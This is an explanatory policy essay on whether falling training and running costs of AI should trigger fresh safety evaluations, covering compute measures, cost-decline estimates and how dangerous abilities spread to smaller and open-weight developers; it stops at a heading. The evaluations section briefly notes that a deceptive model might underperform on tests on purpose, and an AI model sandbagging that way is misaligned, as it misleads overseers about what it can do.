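# Whether compute efficiency gains alone should trigger new AI safety evaluations

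## What are compute efficiency gains, and what do safety evaluations test?

A compute efficiency gain is any change that lets a developer train or run an AI model of a given ability with less computation or for less money. Such gains are frequent. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Safety evaluations test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Developers run most of them, and some governments and outside groups run their own.

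Thorough testing is expensive, so laws and company policies concentrate on "frontier" models, roughly those at the leading edge of their time. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes two competing definitions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Legislators have mostly preferred to use the amount of computation that went into training. Both definitions can miss a model that reproduces the abilities of a two-year-old system at a tenth of the cost. Such a model does not outperform the older system and may fall well below the legal compute threshold, but if the older system could help someone attack a power grid, the new one could too.

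### Compute in training and in use

People in the field use "compute" for both the chips and the amount of calculation the chips perform. Here the amount matters, and it is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a separate quantity.

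Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that speed, ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about a year for 10²⁶. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was the earliest publicly disclosed model to reach 10²⁵. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could have completed more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month.

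The largest training runs do not always produce the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that figure.

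Definitions of "training compute" also vary. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict and compress huge quantities of text, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. Many published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before release. Heim and Koessler (2024) thought the narrower count was good enough, because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. But they also reported that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's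 research service, found that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened. They pointed to models that reason at length before answering and to training on data generated by other models.

Inference compute is what a model uses each time it does a task. One request takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Someone who misuses an existing model pays only for inference and avoids the cost of training a dangerous model.

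### Where the savings come from

Better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Better hardware leaves that number alone and reduces the price of each operation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in a simple model:

performance = A(H(money))

Hardware efficiency (H) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a dollar buys, and it improves as chips get better. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the performance a model gets from each FLOP, which improves with better algorithms. Together, these gains can greatly reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

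Improvements in H and A have the same effect on price, but the difference between them matters a lot to a regulator. As Heim and Koessler explain, cheaper chips let more developers afford a given amount of compute, but they do not change what that compute yields, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is no more dangerous than before. With better algorithms, a dangerous ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP might later take 10²⁴. A rule with a threshold in FLOP will therefore still cover the dangerous model after a hardware gain, but may miss it after an algorithmic one.

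Savings also come from making the model smaller. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision; going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the memory they occupy by three quarters. Someone has to train the large original first, so its developer saves mostly on running costs. Both techniques produce a different model, whereas moving a model to a better chip leaves its parameters unchanged. A distilled or quantized version may have lost some of the original's abilities or refusals.

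### Where the savings go

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $10 per task to run, and then both costs fall to a tenth. A newcomer can train an equally good model for $10 million. Existing users can run the same task for $1. Or the original developer can spend another $100 million to train a better model than any before it.

Pilz and colleagues call the newcomer's opportunity the access effect and the original developer's opportunity the performance effect. Researchers draw the same distinction when they measure algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute.

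A stronger model is already a widely accepted reason to test. The dispute is about efficiency gains alone, meaning cheaper training of an ability that already exists or cheaper running of an existing model. Across the industry, these gains seldom occur without advances in capability, because a discovery that helps a newcomer catch up also helps the leader move ahead. But individual releases routinely offer efficiency gains alone, as when a company releases a small, cheap model that does roughly what its flagship did the year before.

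### Effective compute

Raw FLOP counts from different years are hard to compare, since a 2026 developer gets more out of each operation than a 2020 developer did. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It is the amount of training compute that would have been needed to reach the same performance without the improvement in algorithms. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using algorithms four times as efficient as those of a reference year, then:

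10²⁵ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute

The efficiency multiplier is hard to estimate because many improvements give larger gains in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network at a time might give a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A researcher who measured the gain in the small run and applied it to the large one would report 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute instead of 4 × 10²⁵.

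*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value depends on the scale of training. These were the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a small developer who adopts the leaders' methods may save much less compute than the headline multiplier implies.

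Effective compute also depends on how performance is measured, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure to use or when in a model's life cycle to apply it. A fourfold gain in predicting text may not be a fourfold gain in finding software vulnerabilities. A jump in effective compute is a decent reason to suspect that a model is stronger, but finding out what it can do requires testing it.

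### What safety evaluations test

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and those used in safety work mostly test dangerous tasks. Rijo lists the main ones: meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action beyond human control. Developers compare the results with thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Some evaluators also test whether models can speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that this ability is growing fast and getting harder to measure.

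The scores from these tests look more exact than they are. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the outcome, and a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Heim and Koessler add that a developer, or a deceptive model, might underperform on purpose. After an efficiency gain, evaluators would have to check whether the cheaper model is stronger than the one it replaces. They would also have to consider how many attempts a given budget now buys. If the price fell tenfold, an evaluator who allowed $1,000 worth of attempts at a hacking task last year could buy ten times as many for the same money, and a model that failed within the original number of attempts might succeed within the larger number.

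Safeguard evaluations test whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop people from misusing a model's abilities. An efficiency gain could weaken these safeguards. Compressing a model might damage its refusals, and monitoring might not keep pace with a much larger volume of requests or might start to look too expensive. If monitoring costs a tenth as much as running the model, and the model then becomes ten times cheaper to run while monitoring costs the same, the developer would spend as much on monitoring as on running the model and would be tempted to monitor less.

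Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developer intends, including when no user is trying to misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, placing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A distilled or quantized model could have different tendencies from its parent, and an alignment evaluation would have to find them. When only the hardware has improved, the model should behave the same way in any one task, but rare failures will turn up more often if people use it more. A fault that appears once in a million tasks appears once a day at a million tasks a day, and ten times a day at ten million.

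### Who must test, and who must test again

Safety duties depend on two kinds of rules, which people often confuse when arguing about efficiency. A coverage rule determines which models or developers have safety duties. The legal compute thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, are coverage rules. A retesting rule determines when a developer who already has duties must evaluate again.

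Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter for choosing which models should undergo capability evaluations. That is a sensible use of a crude measure, but it doesn't settle when a model that has been through the filter should be reexamined. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed a similar question. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it, the bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and otherwise as a derivative of the old one. Because such a threshold depends on how much compute a developer uses, a change meant to save compute would rarely cross it.

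Efficiency gains cause different problems for the two sorts of rule. If a newcomer spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers the older model but not the newcomer's. If a large company compresses its own flagship model and sells it at a tenth of the price, the company is already covered, but its earlier test results may not hold for the compressed version. Lowering the threshold would cover the newcomer's model but would not show whether the company's results still hold.

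If an ability costs a tenth as much but no model can do anything new, repeating the same test on the same model with the same number of attempts should teach an evaluator almost nothing. A second evaluation can be informative only if there has been a change in the model's parameters, the number of attempts an attacker can afford, the people who have access, or the safeguards between them and the model. But "no model can do anything new" is an empirical claim, and without at least some testing, nobody can know that it is true of a model that has just been compressed or trained at lower cost.

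## How fast is AI getting cheaper to train and run?

Researchers usually measure how fast AI is getting cheaper by choosing a fixed test score and tracking the minimum needed to reach it over time. Some track the price customers pay for answers of that quality, while others track the compute developers need to train a model that can produce them.

The compute needed to train a model can fall while the cost of running it rises. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model that outperformed the Qwen2.5-72B it had released seven and a half months earlier. Training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of what the older one took. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. On one standard set of benchmarks it produced about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and running the benchmarks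 cost roughly $38, eleven times the older model's $3.40.

### The price of a task

The most thorough figures on price come from the research institute Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average, the price fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, it drops to about 8% of its original level in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), a 13-fold fall.

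Their best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average rate.

The gap arises partly because the price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new. Roodman and Bye found that it falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium while few rivals match them, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down quickly. The early period matters most to a regulator because defences against a dangerous ability would be least developed then.

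Prices also fall at different speeds in different subjects. Roodman and Bye report that they fall 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline can be uneven even within mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Anyone who checked just before the drop would have concluded that hard mathematics was not getting much cheaper.

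Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact, and there are two good reasons to heed the warning. First, they measure prices, which can fall because investors are covering a company's losses. Nils Lehr, who commented on their summary, expected a much flatter curve if those losses were added back. Second, answering an exam question is only part of most real work. Another commenter thought the full cost of a finished, checkable task was probably falling far more slowly, because that also includes retries, checking software and the person who signs off the result.

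Earlier estimates vary a lot, partly because researchers measured different things. Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching various milestones on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, which can matter a lot, as the Qwen pair shows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) accounted for token use by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

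*The Price of Progress* also estimated how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms. It looked only at open-weight models, to remove the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

### A cheap model catches an expensive one

Epoch's averages cover years, and a single release can cut costs much faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, combines many tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, matching the company's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra had come out eleven weeks earlier. If costs fell that much every eleven weeks, they would fall about ten-thousand-fold in a year, which is not a plausible annual rate.

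How far costs fell depends a good deal on the starting model, and Astra was an expensive one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) recorded that its price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it scored no higher on the index at launch. In late September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put the cost per task at $3.26 for Astra, $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.72 for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore cost 78% less than Astra but 64% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores on the index also change over time. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on 3 September, but by 29 September the published gaps implied that Astra was six points ahead.

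OpenAI charged the same price per token for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the newer model scored two points higher. A level of ability that the leading models already had became cheaper. Sol also became more capable, so people who could afford only Sol could now do things they couldn't do before. This makes the change hard to treat as an efficiency gain alone.

### The compute needed for training

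There is less evidence on training, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of the older estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or slightly under threefold a year. That estimate used data from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year. The article also lists the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*, but that figure is for running models, so it supports the two training estimates less than it seems to.

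More recent estimates are considerably higher, at least for developers following others. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in training compute needed to match an existing model's performance. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is attainable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on data from stronger models.

An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong around the end of 2025 estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. It used Epoch's estimates of training compute and the Artificial Analysis index, with thresholds at every five points of the index. For each threshold, it fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to measure how fast the compute requirement was falling. The median across thresholds was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with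 more models was 57-fold.

The individual lines varied widely, with the compute requirement falling twofold a year at one threshold and about thirty-thousand-fold at another. This is partly because the method selects the lowest compute figure at each level, so a single underestimate can set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold because of a few mistaken entries in the database. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had tried much the same method in an appendix and got anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10. The paper describes the method as quite unreliable and bases its main results on another one.

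A critic on LessWrong argued that the high result came mostly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic said both developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, almost any later model that matches it will look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold as Grok 3 about a week later, apparently with far less compute, and a week of progress in algorithms could not explain the difference. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

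When the author reran the numbers without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim had been wrong but still did not accept that the method was sound, and raised other problems. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use.

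The author and the critic ended up with fairly close estimates. The author's overall estimate, which took other evidence into account, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. Both then forecast the least training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. That Chinese model took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The author's forecast implied a 20-fold fall and the critic's about 13-fold, although the critic thought this test would overstate real progress in algorithms. They agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

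### Why small developers may gain less

These rates come from comparing whole models, and a developer with a modest budget cannot simply apply them to its own costs. Many improvements save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the developer of the larger model could cut its compute by 75%, while the developer of the smaller one would save 9%.

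Scale-dependent improvements help less as a follower catches up, because reproducing an old ability with less compute means doing a smaller run than the leader did. If the requirement drops from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ and then to 10²³, the benefit shrinks at each step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of the past gains it examined to improvements of this kind, which is a reason to doubt that a 20-fold annual fall could continue for many years at any one level of ability. Distillation makes a continued fall more plausible, since a small developer can train on the outputs of a model that somebody else trained at great expense.

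Scale also affects how a company measures its own progress. Suppose, following Davidson, that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Some of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove this effect, the company could train a model using the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is:

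(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5

Davidson asks whether AI research could speed up dramatically while compute stays fixed. He thinks the bias is small for that question because he guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. The gap between the two calculations could be much wider for a newcomer with a hundredth of a leader's compute.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

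A new kind of evidence appeared in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a large body of text, and lower is better.

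In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released loss figures for the company's models and proposed loss as a common measure for safety standards. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

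The evaluation group METR then analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). METR fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

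Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates, though Raschka would have preferred training FLOP. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, an analyst would need to know how much compute went into each model and what loss the older methods would have reached with the same amount.

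Part of the contrast also comes from how little loss had changed before. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, almost entirely through better post-training and the move to reasoning models.

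In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) gave a fairly ordinary explanation for the sudden change. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare compute. If so, the steep line largely reflects a backlog being cleared, and it would be rash to project it forward. gw did not claim to be certain, but thought METR should have included this as the baseline explanation. The criticism is fair, because data on thirteen models from one company can't show whether the change of pace will last or the company was catching up with its own plans.

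The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, in part because developers train recent models more heavily on code. Ivanov partly addresses the concern about code in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He calculated the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and other material, and his main result hardly depended on which he used.

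Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of AI progress. Ivanov compared the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

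Capability indexes have not shown the same break as OpenAI's loss curve. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better pretrained model need not score correspondingly better after a long chain of reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The day before, Kaplan had published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Some researchers would like to use such curves to set limits on AI development, but as evidence about efficiency the curves show only that pretraining is still improving.

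### A range for policymakers

Planners could reasonably assume that the compute needed to train a model as capable as an existing one falls 3- to 20-fold a year. The lower figure comes from older work on pretraining and leaves out most of the improvements developers have since made in post-training. The upper figure relies on benchmarks that probably overstate the abilities of newer models. The rate for a particular ability could plausibly fall outside this range, but estimates of several hundredfold or more are based on too few models to use for planning.

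The price of a task falls about 5- to 13-fold a year on average, and much faster soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance. The table shows how long a cost would take to fall to a tenth if each of the main rates held.

| What is falling | Fall per year | Time to reach a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, older pretraining estimate | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Training compute, high catch-up estimate | 20-fold | 9 months |
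| Price per task, low estimate | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Price per task, Epoch average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Price per task, newly reached score | 75-fold | 6 months |

At the training rates in the table, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability would take between nine months and just over two years to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴. That is a wide range for a legislator, but even two years is short compared with the time it takes to pass and amend a law.

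Companies could narrow it without revealing their methods in detail. The most useful step would be to publish each model's training compute next to its loss and benchmark scores, and to list compute used after pretraining separately. Anthropic's recent remarks about the compute behind its Claude models are a start. Davidson also wants companies to publish data showing how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale. Running the same test at a tenth and a hundredth of that scale would help track the spread of dangerous abilities, because newcomers are more likely to be working at those smaller scales.

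All the rates above come from general benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, science, coding and games, and the cost of a dangerous ability may fall faster or slower. Evaluators could estimate that rate directly by recording, every few months, the cheapest model and the smallest budget needed to reach a fixed score on a hacking or biology test.

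## Who gains access to dangerous capabilities when training gets cheaper?

Cheaper training allows more developers to build a model with a given dangerous ability. If one of them publishes the model's parameters, people who could not afford to train it can run it too. The developers with the largest budgets usually reach a new ability first, so they can use their safety tests to warn everyone else of what will soon be widely available. How early that warning comes depends on how quickly other developers catch up.

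### Three developers with different budgets

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer to show how an ability spreads. Large investors in compute try to advance the frontier. Secondary developers spend heavily but don't try to lead, and academics, hobbyists and small collaborations have little to spend. A hypothetical ability, "Capability X", appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. Performance, such as accuracy in predicting text, tends to improve smoothly, but an ability that depends on it can appear suddenly.

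The paper gives no figures for its example of the access effect, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on a training run, and training gets ten times cheaper in each period. At the start, a model with X would cost $5 billion, which none of them can afford. In period 1 the cost falls to $500 million, and the large developer can afford it. The medium developer can afford it in period 2, at $50 million, and the small developer in period 3, at $5 million.

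Each developer can also train a better model on the same budget, which is the performance effect. In period 1, the large developer spends $1 billion on a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. The table converts all three budgets into starting prices in this way.

| Period | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
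| 1 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 2 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

A developer gains X when its figure passes $5 billion. A more dangerous ability, Y, would have cost $50 billion at the start. The large developer reaches Y in period 2, when the medium developer reaches X. The medium developer reaches Y in period 3, when the small one reaches X. The large developer gains every ability first, and the smaller developers gain it later.

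The delay between two developers depends on the ratio of their budgets and the speed of efficiency gains:

delay in years = log(budget ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 3- to 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 9 to 25 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 18 to 50 months behind.

Leading developers can lengthen the delay before others catch up by spending more. Compute for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the large developer in the example raised its budget to $10 billion in period 1, it would reach Y immediately, two periods ahead of the medium developer instead of one.

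Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers have a special responsibility to test their models and share the results. If the large developer finds a dangerous capability in period 1, governments have one period to prepare before the medium developer's model has it and two before the small developer's does. If the large developer doesn't test for the capability, governments could first learn of it from an attack.

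A leader can also use its stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. That advantage may disappear if performance reaches a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s. In some fields, a better model may not help defenders much. Even with a very capable protein predictor, they might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

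### Where the model can fail

The example assumes that all developers have the same methods, which they don't. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When leading developers keep their methods secret, others take longer to catch up.

A secret breakthrough at a smaller company would have the opposite effect. If the medium developer's methods were ten times as efficient as anyone else's, it would reach X in period 1, at the same time as the large developer. If they were a hundred times as efficient, it would have X from the start, and the large developer's tests would give no warning. A hundredfold lead seems unlikely for a general-purpose model, but a tenfold lead over some rivals is more plausible, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently needed much less compute than Grok 3.

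Specialised models are a more obvious exception, because a small laboratory could build a dangerous one before any leading AI company had tested for the same ability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Warnings also depend on how well the leading developer tests its models. The developer might miss an ability that users later discover, and that ability would still spread just as quickly.

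The assumption that developers have only the models they train themselves is the one that fails most often. They can pay to use someone else's model, steal its parameters, or download a model whose developer has published its parameters (an open-weight model). If the medium developer publishes its model's parameters in period 2, the small developer gains X a period early, and so does everyone else with enough hardware to run the model.

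As training gets cheaper, more companies must decide whether to publish their models. If each independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one company, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Cautious companies cannot prevent this by keeping their own models closed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting which systems companies develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

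### How far behind are open-weight models?

For most people who might misuse AI, the relevant delay is the time until a comparable open-weight model appears. Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated that this delay averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The method favors open models. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the delay grew to six months. Epoch gives two further reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. A separate analysis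 of 17 benchmarks found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Epoch's data also suggest that a follower can catch up using far less compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in January 2026, scored 148 on the index and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot got within two points using about a tenth of the compute.

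The best direct evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how GLM-5.2 would fare against a well-protected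 company.

A short delay can leave a large gap in ability when frontier models are improving fast. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that the leading US models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a simulated network attack, while Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The agencies still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

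AISI had cautioned that its July estimate did not show whether open models would soon match the April advances, but by December one apparently had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Moonshot model released in October with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published its model's parameters in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had found a slightly longer delay using Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks.

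Many of these models are too large for a home computer, but in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on two exam-style benchmarks and twelve months in user ratings. The estimate covered models with up to 40 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and left room for only about 8,000 tokens of text. By Epoch's figures, a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens could have only about 25 billion parameters, because the longer text takes up more memory. The estimate is also more than a year old, and small models are especially likely to score well because they were tuned for the benchmarks.

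### Can small models repeat the frontier's discoveries?

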